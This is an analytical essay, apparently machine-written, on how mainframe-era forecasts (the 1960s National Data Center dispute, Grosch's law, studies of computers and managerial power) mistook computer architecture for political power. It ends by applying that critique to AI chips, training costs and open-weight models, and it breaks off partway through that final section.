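# Mistakes in mainframe-era forecasts of computer-driven centralization, and whether forecasts about AI and power repeat them

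## What people in the mainframe era feared from computers

From the late 1950s to the 1980s, many people in the United States and Western Europe forecast that large computers would concentrate power. They expected governments to hold everything there was to know about their citizens, and top managers to run big companies with little help from the people below them. Much of what they feared did happen, but often later than they expected, in another form, or through organisations they were not watching. People now make similar forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), expecting it to shift political, economic or military control to fewer people, with fewer checks on them. To judge whether these newer forecasts repeat the older mistakes, we first need to identify those mistakes. A good place to look is the fight over the National Data Center, a 1965 proposal to pool the US government's statistical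 data in one computer centre, which officials had abandoned by the end of the decade.

### Mainframes, data banks and dossiers

A mainframe was a large, expensive computer that a whole organisation shared, and it was the dominant kind of computer until about 1980. It filled a room and had its own staff. Few organisations could afford one for each department, so departments took turns: a user handed in a job and came back later for the printout. By the early 1960s engineers had found a way to avoid this wait. *Reading "All About" Computerization* (Kling, 1994) describes how dozens of people could "time-share" one machine from screens in their own offices. They still relied on a single machine that somebody had to run, so it was natural to think of computing as centralised.

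Clerks fed information into the early machines on punch cards, in which patterns of holes stood for letters and numbers. Herman Hollerith had developed the cards for the 1890 census. Magnetic tape arrived in the early 1950s with the Univac I, a computer developed for the Census Bureau. One reel could hold the contents of more than 100,000 cards, according to Yorsz (1976), in *A Study of the Movement for A National Statistical Data Center (1960-1967)*. Agencies had been throwing out old cards to make room for new ones. With tape they could keep the raw records, use them to answer new questions, and send copies to other agencies. Amelia Acker points out in *How “Archive” Became a Verb*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that punch cards had in effect protected people's privacy because sorting them took so long. Tape unintentionally removed much of that protection.

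In the mainframe era, a "data bank" was a body of records that a computer could search. A "dossier" was a file on one named person, usually compiled from several sources and often in secret. The word "dossier" strongly influenced the debate. *Personal Privacy in an Information Society* (1977), the report of the federal Privacy Protection Study Commission, said that any discussion of threats to privacy tended to bring to mind government agents who secretly investigated people and compiled dossiers on them.

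Statisticians and the public also meant different things by a "record". Alan Westin, a legal scholar, sorted personal records by their purpose, in a scheme that Yorsz reproduces. An administrative record comes from a transaction, such as a marriage or a loan. An intelligence record, such as a police file or a security clearance, contains what informants and investigators said about someone. A statistical record comes from a census or a survey, and statisticians normally remove the name once they have what they need. Federal statisticians had a long tradition of keeping the three kinds apart and using each only for its own purpose, but most people outside the profession had never heard of it.

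Holt counts Westin's *Privacy and Freedom* (1967) among the most influential of a run of books on the subject (*60 Years Ago, Congress Warned Us About the Surveillance State. What Happened?*). Westin defined privacy as people's claim to decide for themselves when, how and how much others learn about them. By that definition, a government can invade someone's privacy by compiling a file on them, even if it never uses the file, because they no longer decide what it learns about them.

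The files people feared did exist. In 1966 a Senate subcommittee asked federal agencies what they held on individuals, and the answers totaled more than three billion records, including criminal histories and mental health records. The Senate Subcommittee on Constitutional Rights pressed harder in a later inquiry, published as *Federal Data Banks and Constitutional Rights* (1974), and its staff got 54 agencies to acknowledge 858 data banks with more than 1.25 billion records. The two totals can't both be full counts of the same thing, and some agencies never replied. The senators learned of several systems by luck, including an Army computer system for political surveillance that they read about in a magazine.

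### The National Data Center

Holt credits the data center to President Lyndon Johnson and the Great Society, Johnson's large programme of social legislation. In longer histories, Kraus (*Statistical Déjà Vu*, 2013) and Yorsz, who interviewed several of the people involved, instead trace the idea to economists who wanted better data.

The central figure was Richard Ruggles, an economist at Yale. Starting in 1962, he and a small committee visited government agencies to find out what statistics they had and what became of them. In April 1965 the committee reported that 20 agencies held over 600 major data sets, on about 100 million punch cards and 30,000 computer tapes. The public had paid for all this, but researchers often could not find out what existed, let alone use it, and some agencies destroyed their raw data after publishing their own tables. The committee asked the Bureau of the Budget,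 the president's budget office, to set up a national data center that would do for data roughly what the Library of Congress does for books. It wrote little about confidentiality, suggesting that the center could release totals instead of individual answers, or leave out details such as a person's location.

The Bureau then hired a consultant, Edgar Dunn, who cared more about making files compatible than about moving them into one building. But Dunn also listed 9,000 tapes that a centre could collect within a year for about $260,000, and noted that the Bureau could probably find the money without first asking Congress. After that, hardly anyone outside the profession could distinguish Dunn's plan from that of Ruggles, who did want one big collection. Ruggles persuaded the Bureau's director, Charles Schultze, to commission a third study, led by the economist Carl Kaysen. This was the committee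 Johnson announced in December 1965. Ruggles sat on it and, by Yorsz's account, was the main author of its report. In October 1966 the committee recommended a single facility for all the government's large bodies of demographic, economic and social data, overseen by a new Director of the Federal Statistical System.

By then the plan had almost no chance of going ahead. Dunn had testified in June before a Senate subcommittee under Edward Long of Missouri, which was mostly interested in wiretaps and hidden microphones. The House hearings of July 26 to 28, 1966, dealt only with the data center. Cornelius Gallagher of New Jersey, who chaired them, had recently investigated federal agencies' use of personality tests. *The Federal Data Center* (Chartrand, 1968), a Library of Congress summary for Congress, reports that Gallagher said he wanted to create "a climate of concern" that would lead to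 guidelines. He did not ask for a ban on computers, and he granted that government should work more efficiently.

Vance Packard, author of the best seller *The Naked Society* (1964), testified first. He suspected that Big Brother, the all-seeing ruler in George Orwell's novel *1984*, might turn out in America to be "a relentless bureaucrat obsessed with efficiency" rather than someone seeking power. This was a better forecast than most of what the newspapers printed that summer, because it could come true without a tyrant, as long as officials were good at their jobs and had no reason to stop.

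Charles Reich, a law professor at Yale, gave the most concrete example. He often filled in evaluation forms on former students. An employer who received one could telephone to ask what he had meant, and a student who saw it could respond. Once the form was in a central file, Reich thought, people would accept it without question, and a negative comment would remain there ten years later, when nobody would otherwise have looked for it. Frank Horton, a member of the subcommittee, worried instead that computers would "treat us as machines" and sort people into schools, jobs and even marriages. Two computer specialists, Paul Baran and Burton Squires, described how hard it would be to keep intruders out, and Baran added that many connected computers could also threaten privacy.

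The government's side did badly. Gallagher asked Raymond Bowman, the official in charge of statistical standards, why the Ruggles and Dunn reports had so little on privacy. Bowman explained that statisticians were so used to keeping answers confidential that "it didn't get mentioned. I am very sorry." Ruggles then had to explain that the centre could not simply delete people's names, because a computer needs a name or number that appears in both records to match a person's tax record with their census record. Several congressmen considered any file with names in it an intelligence file, whatever its owners called it, while Ruggles saw it as raw material for a table. There was evidence for both views, since the Census Bureau had an excellent record of keeping answers confidential and the tax authorities, in Yorsz's judgement, had an abysmal one.

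Gallagher's conclusion, which he gave to the House that August, was more careful than his reputation suggests. He accepted that nobody at the Bureau of the Budget intended to build dossiers. He worried about "what an innocent statistical center could turn into as the years roll by", as officials came under pressure to add more and more about each person. The statisticians mostly offered assurances about their present intentions, which didn't address this worry. Gallagher later added a list of technical dangers, from plain errors to misuse by remote users.

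The newspapers were much less restrained. Kraus collects headlines such as "A Giant Peeping Tom" and "Computer as Big Brother". Editors at the *Wall Street Journal* called the plan an "incipient octopus", and a writer in the *Chicago Sentinel* warned of a Gestapo that could list every pacifist or Roman Catholic in the country at the push of a button. Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president in 1964, said in the *Los Angeles Times* that the center would give the White House the power of a police state. Ordinary citizens wrote to Congress and the president, including a nun who called the project hazardous, and the Daughters of the American Revolution passed a resolution against it. Canon Michael Hamilton was one exception. In a sermon at Washington Cathedral, he asked what would happen if a tyrant got hold of the files, but still thought the country should go ahead with caution.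 The worry also reached Britain, where a government committee was looking into privacy by 1971. In *Threats to Privacy Computer Data Banks Will Collect and Store Dossiers*, the *Daily Telegraph* correspondent Ball expected privacy to replace pollution as the fashionable issue of that year.

Arthur Miller, a law professor at Michigan, became the best-known academic critic of the plan. In *The Atlantic* in November 1967, he warned that a central computer might become the heart of a government surveillance system. His book *The Assault on Privacy* (1971) covered private industry as well as government, making it one of the broader forecasts of the period.

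The economists seem to have been bewildered. After the Senate hearing, Dunn wrote in a memorandum that he did not have "the foggiest idea what kicked it off". He later called his neglect of privacy "a gigantic oversight". Kaysen wrote that his committee had taken on a "totally unglamorous task" and had not expected any controversy. After the House hearings, the committee added a two-page appendix on privacy to its report.

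In March 1967 Gallagher announced that Schultze had promised to take no further action before a full study of the consequences. In August 1968 Gallagher's subcommittee recommended that the government postpone the center until its planners had worked out the technical requirements for protecting privacy. It wanted any later center to be under an independent commission, with data only in aggregate form so that no one could identify individuals. The Nixon administration, which took office in 1969, disliked centralization on principle, and the idea went no further, but the dispute contributed to the Privacy Act of 1974.

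Yorsz's interviews suggest that the data center had little support within the government. Bowman had never been keen. The Census Bureau was the only statistical agency to take an interest, and its chief statistician, Morris Hansen, thought that pooling the files on a large scale was unnecessary and inefficient. Commissions had repeatedly urged the government to centralise its statistics, in studies going back to 1844, but mostly the opposite had happened. The three largest statistical agencies' share of federal spending on major statistical programmes fell from 92% in 1934 to 60% in 1966. The data center's defeat is therefore weaker evidence that public alarm can stop centralisation, though the critics could still have been right about what the center might have become.

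### What a framing error is

A framing error is a mistake about which variable, actor, or form of a development a forecast should track. It misleads even if every estimate in the forecast is right. It differs from a bad estimate, which gets the number wrong for the right quantity, and from a bad date, which gets the year wrong for the right development.

The data center supplies an example of each.

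- **Bad estimate.** Dunn guessed that a complete archive would take some 20,000 reels of tape, and later stressed how crude the guess was. If the true figure had been 60,000, Dunn would have made a bad estimate, and a better count would have fixed it.
- **Bad date.** One observer wrote in 1967 that the plan had come to look like a design to bring Orwell's *1984* "at least as close as 1970". Anyone who took this as a literal forecast had the wrong year.
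- **Framing error.** The congressmen of 1966 watched the federal government. As Acker notes in Issues in Science and Technology, they paid very little attention to the insurance companies, credit bureaus, polling firms and advertising agencies that were also collecting data on large populations.

A forecaster in 1966 could have predicted the exact number of federal records for every year to the end of the century and still have missed those firms. One way to classify the mistake in an old forecast is to replace its numbers and dates with the true ones and ask whether a reader would then have looked in the right place. If so, the mistake was in the estimate or the date; otherwise, it was in the framing.

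Whether a forecast contains a framing error depends on the question the forecaster meant to answer. Someone who asked whether the government would abuse its own files was right to watch federal files, and the Army's surveillance system shows that the question was sensible. The error appears only when the same person draws a wider conclusion, for instance that Americans' privacy is safe because the government has no central computer. The charge is easy to make unfairly, because a critic can say of any forecaster that they should have looked somewhere else. To support the charge, the critic has to show which danger the forecast was meant to warn people about, and that this danger appeared where the forecaster was not looking.

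### Why so many forecasts had the same shape

Rob Kling, who spent much of his career studying how organisations really used computers, argued that writers on the subject kept leaving out the same things because much non-fiction about computers follows the conventions of a genre, as romances and horror films do. These conventions make the writing easy to follow, but they also limit what the author can say. For example, it is hard to fit committees, budgets and people who get by without a clear plan into a book about how computers will free or enslave us.

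Kling called the two popular genres technological utopianism and technological anti-utopianism. Although they reach opposite conclusions, writers in both genres describe the future, assume that everyone experiences a machine in the same way (or divide people into two groups at most), and present the technology as dominating social life. They differ most in their treatment of conflict, which utopians leave out. Anti-utopians include one great conflict, such as government agencies against the public, but make it so lopsided that the weaker side hardly resists. In both genres, the predicted changes follow almost automatically once the technology exists. Kling thought this simple view of cause and effect made such writing forceful but was also its fatal flaw.

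Kling's alternatives were three more empirical kinds of writing: close observation of computers in use (he called it social realism), social theory, and studies that measure a few well-defined concepts. He contrasted two books on government and police databases to show the difference. David Burnham's *The Rise of the Computer State* rests on dozens of interviews, but Burnham treats every system as one more abuse, including one for finding parents who disappeared to avoid paying child support. Kenneth Laudon's *Dossier Society* is also critical of police systems, and Kling classed it as social realism.

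Kling's examples of anti-utopian writing come mostly from the 1970s and 1980s, but the press coverage of 1966 closely fits his description, with one machine, one watcher and a public that can only be watched. The economists wrote in the utopian style, describing the system under ideal conditions, where every safeguard held and every official behaved as the Census Bureau's did. The two sides disagreed about nearly everything else, but both pictured a single powerful installation controlled by the federal government.

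Authors who share a set of conventions tend to overlook the same things, which is a reason to expect similar framing errors in their forecasts. But a forecast can follow every convention of its genre and still be correct. Kling considered both genres legitimate ways to explore the limits of what is possible, and he conceded that close observers of the present are poor guides to the long run.

### Five mistakes, and two ways to misjudge them

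Five mistakes recur in forecasts from the mainframe era:

1. Forecasters inferred who would hold power from how computers were built, so that one big machine meant central control and many small ones meant freedom.
2. They watched for a single central file, although separate files that someone can link may reveal just as much about a person.
3. They expected the state to take personal data by compulsion, and gave little thought to people who would hand it to companies in return for convenience, credit or company.
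4. They treated an early policy victory, such as the defeat of the data center, as if it were permanent.
5. They assumed that surveillance and decision systems would work as designed, and so misjudged both how much control the systems would give and what harm they would do.

Not everyone made these forecasting mistakes, and it is easy to be unfair to the people who did. Hindsight makes an outcome seem obvious, so the people who missed it look foolish. It also makes others look like prophets, because later writers quote the sentences that came true. *The Great Society, Data Privacy, and the Law of Unintended Consequences* (Holt, 2022) calls Gallagher "remarkably prescient" for a 1967 speech about a transparent world in which anyone could see into a person's home, finances and health. In the same passage, Gallagher predicted that "a few overzealous members of a bureaucratic elite" would hold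 the power, but by Holt's own account, corporations became the chief keepers of Americans' private data.

The best protection against hindsight is to read what people wrote before they knew the outcome. When Chartrand summarised the affair for Congress in June 1968, more than a year after Schultze had backed down, he still considered it unresolved whether the government should centralise its data. Histories that date the plan's end to the autumn of 1966 are probably right about its prospects, but hardly anyone could have known that at the time.

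The other mistake is to treat newspaper headlines as the experts' forecasts. Headlines survive best from 1966, partly because Gallagher had dozens of press articles reprinted in the *Congressional Record*. The witnesses were more guarded than the headline writers. Packard spoke of a hunch about what Big Brother might be like *if* he ever came. Baran told the subcommittee that large interconnected systems "can pose the danger" of a loss of privacy. The proposal did not even include the data bank of personal files that most people feared. Chartrand records the subcommittee's own acknowledgement that apparently no one had proposed such a data bank yet, and that many people saw the data center as a first step towards it. Most of the experts predicted something slower and vaguer than a police state by 1970, and their forecasts are much harder to mark right or wrong. Somebody who scores the headlines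 instead will conclude that the experts predicted a police state by that date and were wrong.

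## Inferring who holds power from how computers are built

Much of the alarm about the National Data Center came from an argument about machines, which has three premises:

1. Computing is cheapest in one large machine, so a government or company will end up with one.
2. Whoever runs the machine controls the information in it.
3. Whoever controls the information rules.

Anyone who accepts all three premises can infer who will be in charge of an organisation from its computing architecture, meaning how it arranges its computers physically and organisationally. By this reasoning, one central machine means that a few people at the centre will rule. Later forecasters reversed the argument and concluded that many small machines would spread power out. That doesn't follow even if the premises are true, because people at the centre may have other ways to get information.

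The first premise had the best evidence behind it, and for about 25 years it was roughly true.

### Grosch's law and the computer utility

In 1953 the computer specialist Herbert Grosch proposed a general rule that to do a calculation ten times as cheaply, you had to do it a hundred times as fast (quoted in Shape of Code's *early research on economies of scale for computer systems*, 2025). A multiplication on a desk calculator cost about four cents, he wrote, while a big machine could do a million in an hour for $400, or 25 for a cent.

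People usually state Grosch's law in another form, that computing power rises with the square of cost, or P = kC², where P is the machine's speed, C is its cost and k is a constant. Suppose a $1 million computer does one unit of work per second. A $2 million computer then does four units, and a $10 million computer does 100. Ten departments with $1 million each could buy their own computers and get ten units in total, or pool their money to buy one large computer and get 100. In general, n departments with equal budgets get n times as much computing if they share one computer.

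Grosch's prices are consistent with his law. The cost of a multiplication fell by a factor of 100, from four cents to a twenty-fifth of a cent, so the big machine should have been 10,000 times as fast as the desk calculator. That implies 100 multiplications an hour on the desk calculator, or one every 36 seconds, which seems about right. Kenneth Knight later collected data on computers from 1953 to 1961, and the curve that best fits them is close to Grosch's, according to Shape of Code. Managers took the law seriously. King (1984) recounts in *Centralized vs. decentralized computing* that until the late 1970s, nearly everyone who wrote about the question concluded that centralising computers saved money, whatever its other effects.

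If bigger is always cheaper, the logical end point is a machine that serves a whole city or country. Forecasters called this a "computer utility", whose customers would share a distant machine and pay for what they used. In 1961 the computer scientist John McCarthy suggested that companies might one day sell computing as they sold telephone service. In 1964 Martin Greenberger of MIT wrote in *The Atlantic* that by 2000 such a service might be as common as the telephone already was.

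Grosch's law implies that this business would tend towards monopoly. If two equal suppliers merged and replaced their machines with one twice as powerful as either, the new machine would cost only about 1.4 times as much as one of the old ones (the square root of two), making each calculation about 29% cheaper. The largest supplier could always undercut the others, and everyone would eventually depend on a single company.

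The law stopped favouring one big machine when small computers became cheap. By the mid-1980s, according to *Grosch's law re-revisited*, it still seemed to hold among computers of similar size and power, but not across those groups. A large mainframe was still a better buy than a small mainframe, but no longer necessarily a better buy than a roomful of microcomputers. Grosch disagreed. In Computerwoche's *Grosch's Law Revisited*, he pointed out that a $5,000 desktop machine cost more than that once you added the disks, printers and software it needed for real work. He had a point, and King also warned that the processor was only part of the cost. But departments could now plausibly claim they could afford their own computer.

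### Where the machine is and who decides

King separates three things people meant by "centralised": who makes the decisions (control), where the equipment and staff are (location), and which unit has the job (function). Grosch's law concerns the cost of equipment, so it bears mainly on location. A company can let each department decide what to run on its only computer, or settle every question at headquarters even though each office has its own.

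The second premise assumes that a computer's location determines who controls it. King reports that companies which put their machines in one place did usually centralise control over computing as well. Some evidence also links a computer's location to where other decisions were made. Peter Blau and colleagues studied 110 manufacturing companies in New Jersey in the 1970s. They found that decisions tended to move down to divisions or plants that had computers on site, and up when the computer was elsewhere, generally at head office.

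This is probably the best evidence for inferring power from architecture, but the causation could run the other way. A head office that likes to make decisions will also want to own the computer, so the computer's location would be a result of the office's power rather than the source of it. King leaned towards this view. He thought that managers who argued about the cost of computers were often really arguing about control, and that the effects of computing depended first on what people wanted from it and then on the technology.

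### Leavitt and Whisler's forecast for managers

The best-known forecast about computers and power inside companies was Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler's "Management in the 1980's", published in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1958. It predicted that computers would sharply reduce the number of middle managers. *The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers* (Pinsonneault and Kraemer, 1993) sets out the reasoning behind this and similar predictions. The forecasters reasoned that middle managers mostly carried information between the top of a company and the people who ran its operations. Computers would do this instead, so top managers could bypass the middle and make more decisions themselves. A few middle managers would rise to the top and most would sink into routine work, leaving the company shaped like an hourglass.

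This forecast relies on a version of the third premise, that top managers will make the decisions once they can get information directly. It doesn't depend on Grosch's law, or even on there being a single machine.

Leavitt returned to the subject in about 1966 with Klahr, in *Tasks, Organization Structures, and Computer Programs*. They saw large effects on routine jobs but little effect on top managers, and they conceded that middle managers had "not been swept away". Information seemed to be moving to the centre, but it was not clear that decisions were moving too. Some companies used their central stores of information to make decisions centrally, while in others people at every level used them to make the same decisions as before, or more of them. Leavitt also noted that 1966 was not yet 1986. That is a fair defence, but it doesn't settle whether the forecast was wrong or only early.

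Pinsonneault and Kraemer reviewed sixteen later studies and found that they contradicted one another. Seven suggested that computers led to fewer middle managers and nine suggested more, although some measured only a related change, such as where people made decisions. Whisler interviewed staff at 19 insurance companies and found that computers had reduced the number of management levels. But another researcher found that at a shoe manufacturer, clerical staff fell by 17% while managerial staff rose by more than 22%. A study of 53 state employment agencies suggested how computers might give middle managers more to do. Computers took over routine tasks from junior managers. Their bosses noticed the spare time and handed down some of their own work, and the bosses' bosses then did the same.

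The second group of studies was larger and mostly more systematic, but Pinsonneault and Kraemer did not side with either group. Hardly any of the researchers had clearly defined "middle manager". The dates of the studies may matter too. Crowston, Malone and Lin, in *Cognitive Science and Organizational Design*, cite an observation that studies from before 1970 tended to find centralisation and later ones decentralisation. Computers were getting smaller over those years, so this shift could support the architectural argument, but people's growing familiarity with computers could equally explain it.

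Pinsonneault and Kraemer's own explanation was that the outcome depends on who controls computing and on who makes the organisation's other decisions. Top managers have reason to replace people who can withhold or slant the information that reaches them. Middle managers have reason to use computers to get more staff and equipment, since their pay and status depend on the size of their unit. The second factor matters because middle managers do more routine work, which is easier to computerise, where the top makes most of the decisions. Together these give four predictions for the number of middle managers:

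| | Top makes most other decisions | Middle managers make many other decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Top managers control computing** | Large fall | Small fall |
| **Middle managers control computing** | Small rise | Large rise |

A later survey of 155 city governments, *Middle Management Downsizing*, found a similar pattern: cities with more information technology tended to have fewer middle managers where authority was centralised and more where it was not. Daniel Robey's 1981 study of eight organisations in five countries partly fits this pattern. In most of them, new information systems did not change the formal structure and reinforced the existing distribution of authority. When the structure did change, it tended to become more centralised. Joey George and John King reviewed the debate in 1991 and also put more weight on managers' choices and organisational politics than on the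 effects of computers themselves.

### Power in 42 American cities

Kraemer and Dutton (1979), in *The Interests Served by Technological Reform*, asked directly who had gained power from computers. They used data from a research team's 1976 study of 42 US cities with more than 50,000 people. All the cities had computers, and the team chose ones that differed in how advanced their computing was and how they organised it. Officials filled in questionnaires, and six investigators visited the cities, spending an average of three person-weeks on each. The investigators then judged whether computing had raised, lowered or not affected the influence of each kind of official.

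Kraemer and Dutton tested five rival hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Who should gain from computing |
| --- | --- |
| Bureaucratic politics | Top managers, such as an appointed city manager |
| Technocratic politics | Technical experts, in this case planners who could analyse and model data |
| Old-style politics | Elected mayors and councils |
| Pluralistic politics | All of these groups, because all of them influence decisions about computing |
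| Reinforcement politics | Whoever already controls the city government |

They started with how much officials used computers, because a data bank that nobody consults is unlikely to make anyone powerful. The data banks held facts about a city's people and economy. Any given kind of official generally used them in only about 10% of the cities, and in about half the cities officials used them only in exceptional cases. Officials made more use of operational systems, which held the government's own records of spending, staff and workloads. In about half the cities, managers generally used these to monitor departments, make decisions and support their policy positions. So officials mostly ignored the systems that most resembled the feared data bank, which counts against the third premise.

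Computing had changed the influence of at least one kind of official in about 80% of the 42 cities sampled. Some officials had gained influence in 54% of the cities, and some had lost it in 27%. Planners and top managers each gained in about 27%, mayors in 19% and department heads in 18%. City councils did worst, gaining in 5% and losing in 20%. In their closing discussion, Kraemer and Dutton say planners gained in about a third of the cities, but they don't explain the difference. With this sample, 27% is about eleven cities and 5% is two, so the smaller gaps between officials don't mean much.

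Kraemer and Dutton defined a power shift as one person gaining power that another loses, but their totals don't fit that definition well. The 54% and 27% add up to almost exactly the share of cities that saw any effect, so hardly any city can have had both a winner and a loser. Most of the recorded effects seem to have been officials becoming more or less effective, without an identifiable rival.

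Kraemer and Dutton concluded that reinforcement politics fitted their results best, meaning that computers tend to strengthen whoever already controls the organisation that adopts them. The results at first looked pluralistic, because several kinds of official had gained influence and where one kind used computers heavily the others usually did too. But under pluralism, officials should have gained together in the same cities, whereas different officials had gained in different cities. The structure of the government helped to explain which. Computing tended to favour the mayor in cities with a strong elected mayor, and the manager in cities where the council appointed a professional to run the city. In larger cities, where departments already had more independence, influence tended to move from the top manager to planners and departments.

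A claim like this can easily become circular if researchers decide who was strong by looking at who gained. Kraemer and Dutton mostly avoided this problem by using facts that did not depend on the outcome, such as a city's size and form of government. They acknowledged other limits. Their study covered only American cities with at least a moderate amount of computing. They used one of several possible definitions of a power shift, and they observed only one moment in a process that takes years. They also looked only at rivalry inside city governments, so they could say little about whether computers had given those governments more power over the public.

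Other research supports this. Kraemer and Dutton cite Alan Westin's case studies of federal, state and local agencies, which found that computers had consolidated governmental power without redistributing it, and that information specialists had not displaced the old elites. They also cite Erik Hoffman, who expected Soviet party leaders to use computers to pursue the aims they already had. Local governments in the United States had fragmented, decentralised computer systems, while those in Germany and Scandinavia had more integrated and centralised ones, matching each country's politics. Grosch's law was the same in all of these countries, so it cannot explain the difference. Politics shaped the architecture there, which is the opposite of what the forecasters assumed.

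### The same inference in reverse

When small computers arrived, some writers still inferred who would hold power from how computers were built, but now they predicted that power would spread. Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, argued in *Technologies of Freedom* (1983) that means of communication favour freedom when they are dispersed and widely available, as microcomputers were, and central control when they are concentrated and scarce. He was more careful than many later enthusiasts, because he thought law and policy would decide whether the new electronic media stayed free.

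The political theorist Langdon Winner attacked the more enthusiastic version in his mid-1980s essay "Mythinformation". He described believers in a computer revolution as assuming that people lack information, that information is knowledge, that knowledge is power, and that wider access to information will therefore make society more equal. This is the third premise again, applied to citizens instead of bureaucrats. Winner expected large organisations to gain more, since they already had the money and staff to act on what they learned.

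The internet revived the argument, because any computer on it can send out its own messages, whether it belongs to a student or a large company, and computing kept getting cheaper. Writers such as George Gilder inferred that power would pass from large hierarchies to individuals. Agre (2002), in *Real-Time Politics*, objected that you can infer little about power from an equal ability to send data, because power also depends on things like brand names, economies of scale and long-standing personal contacts. The internet helps big and small players alike, so you have to study the particular market or political system to find out who gains more. Agre also described a school of thought that expected the same network to centralize power, because distant regions had once enjoyed some independence when the emperor was far away, and now the emperor could be everywhere. If the same architecture supports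 both forecasts, it can't be used on its own to decide between them.

The intentions of the people who build a machine also don't determine who gains power from it. Lee Felsenstein, one of the few people who, according to Agre, can claim to have invented the personal computer, was a Berkeley activist. He wanted to automate the telephone bulletin boards that volunteers ran for political movements, and mainframes were far too large and expensive for that job. Other people then used the technology for their own purposes. Agre gives a later example in which cheap computing had two opposite effects on elections. Campaigns could study public opinion in more detail and compete for the last few undecided voters, which tends to make elections closer. But parties that controlled redistricting could use similar tools to make their seats safe.

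Computing became more centralised again after 2006, when Amazon began renting out computing power over the internet. Google and Microsoft built similar businesses, and many organisations moved their work from their own computers to these companies' data centres. The result looks a lot like the computer utility of the 1960s, though with several suppliers. Someone who inferred power from architecture would have to conclude that power was concentrated in 1965, dispersed in 1990 and concentrated again by 2015. Control of governments and companies is unlikely to have swung back and forth like that. The owner of a large machine does have some power over the people who rent it. Amazon could stop hosting the social network Parler, as it did in January 2021, but it does not gain control of a bank by renting computers to it.

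### Is reinforcement a form of concentration?

The best reply to this argument is that reinforcement politics is also harmful. If computers strengthen the people who are already in control, they concentrate power further, which is what the mainframe forecasters feared. Kraemer and Dutton write that computing "accentuates existing inequalities of influence". They also found that managers who used computers to monitor their departments clearly gained influence over their subordinates. Rule and colleagues found something similar in interviews at 184 private firms, where computers helped management exercise closer and more precise control.

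Governments' choices about what to computerise also support the objection. Kling and Kraemer (1981), in *The Political Character of Computing Developments*, used a survey of more than 700 city and county governments and concluded that computing had widened the choices of top administrators more than those of citizens. Kraemer and Kling (1985), in *The Political Character of Computerization in Service Organizations*, listed 264 applications that at least one local government had used, and sorted them by whether they served the public directly and how much control they involved. Services to the public that involved little control, such as library lending, made up 19% of the list but only 10% of the applications that cities ran and 16% of those that counties ran.

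These figures are stronger evidence of neglect than of tighter control. Routine administration, such as payroll, exceeded its share of the list by the most, at 51% against 40%. Applications for controlling the public, such as police warrant files, were about as common in cities as on the list. The list is also an imperfect basis for comparison, since it contains only uses that some local government had already thought of.

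The objection does work against anyone who takes reinforcement to mean that computers were harmless. Agre's distinction between reinforcement and amplification helps explain why. Researchers who look for reinforcement ask whether the basic structure of power has survived, and usually find that it has, while those who look for amplification ask which existing pressures have become stronger and leave open whether they will eventually change the structure. For example, a city manager who can suddenly see every department's spending still has the same title, and the organisation chart may not change for years.

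Kraemer and Dutton also didn't show that the critics of 1966 were wrong about the relationship between the government and the public, because they didn't measure it. They noted that sending utility bills by computer makes no obvious difference to the balance of power between a mayor and a city manager, but may subtly affect the government's control over the people billed.

A narrower criticism still holds, which is that inferring who holds power from how computers are built is a framing error, even where power did become more concentrated. A forecaster in 1965 who knew the exact number, size and location of every computer that American cities would own twenty years later still could not have worked out that computers would tend to help the mayor in one city and the appointed manager in another. The city charters would have been more useful for predicting that.

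Architecture still mattered because it affected who could afford to take part. When computing came only in large units, a department that wanted its own had to persuade someone at the centre to pay for it. Minicomputers made it easier to go ahead alone. Questions about who owns the compute that trains AI models, or who can download an open-weight model, are similarly about who can take part. In 1976, all 42 city governments already had computers, and who gained still depended largely on who was in charge beforehand.

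## Inferring political power from AI chips, data centres and model ownership

People who worry about AI and power often start from hardware too. Their argument has three premises:

1. Leading AI models need huge amounts of compute, meaning the processing power used to train and run them, and few organisations own enough of it.
2. Whoever owns the compute controls other people's access to AI.
3. Whoever controls access to AI gains political power.

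*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, reports that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value early in 2026. It also reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google controlled over two-thirds of the world's AI compute. The paper treats unequal access to hardware as one of several ways to gain power from AI, and doesn't infer directly from these shares who will rule. It calls a concentration of power extreme only if a few people severely disempower the majority and nobody can reverse it. But because market shares are easy to count, people may be tempted to treat them as a measure of power.

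### What it costs to train a leading model

The largest buyers of compute are spending more than most governments could. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta each planned more than $100 billion of capital spending for 2026, much of it for data centres. Together they spent several hundred billion dollars in 2025.

Companies rarely publish what a model cost to train, but we can estimate this roughly from the number of operations the training took. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If one chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training Grok 4 would take about 350 million chip-hours and cost about $700 million. The table applies the same assumptions to two other models and adds their scores on Epoch AI's index, which combines results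 from many benchmarks.

| Model | Released | Operations | Estimated cost of training | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 (closed) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | $690 million | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (closed) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | $92 million | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | $8 million | 148.2 |

These costs leave out salaries, experiments and failed attempts. Epoch AI calls its compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and each score could be off by several points. Even so, half a year after Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot did about as well with roughly 1% of the compute. Companies that follow can copy published methods, use more efficient algorithms and sometimes train on the leaders' outputs.

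A developer needs a lot of scarce compute to be first, but much less to have a capable model a few months later. The cost of being first has probably risen since 2025. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) expected the largest training runs to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

The economics also differ from those of mainframes. Under Grosch's law, a bigger computer made each calculation cheaper, so small users saved money by sharing one. AI chips cost roughly the same per calculation whether you buy eight or 100,000. Small organisations can't train a leading model because it takes more computation than they can manage. On the assumptions above, 100,000 chips could train Grok 4 in less than five months, while a single eight-chip server would need about 5,000 years.

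### Who can get a good model

The second premise, that owning most of the world's compute gives much control over who can use AI, fails if open-weight models are nearly as good as closed ones. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it, and its developer can't take the copies back.

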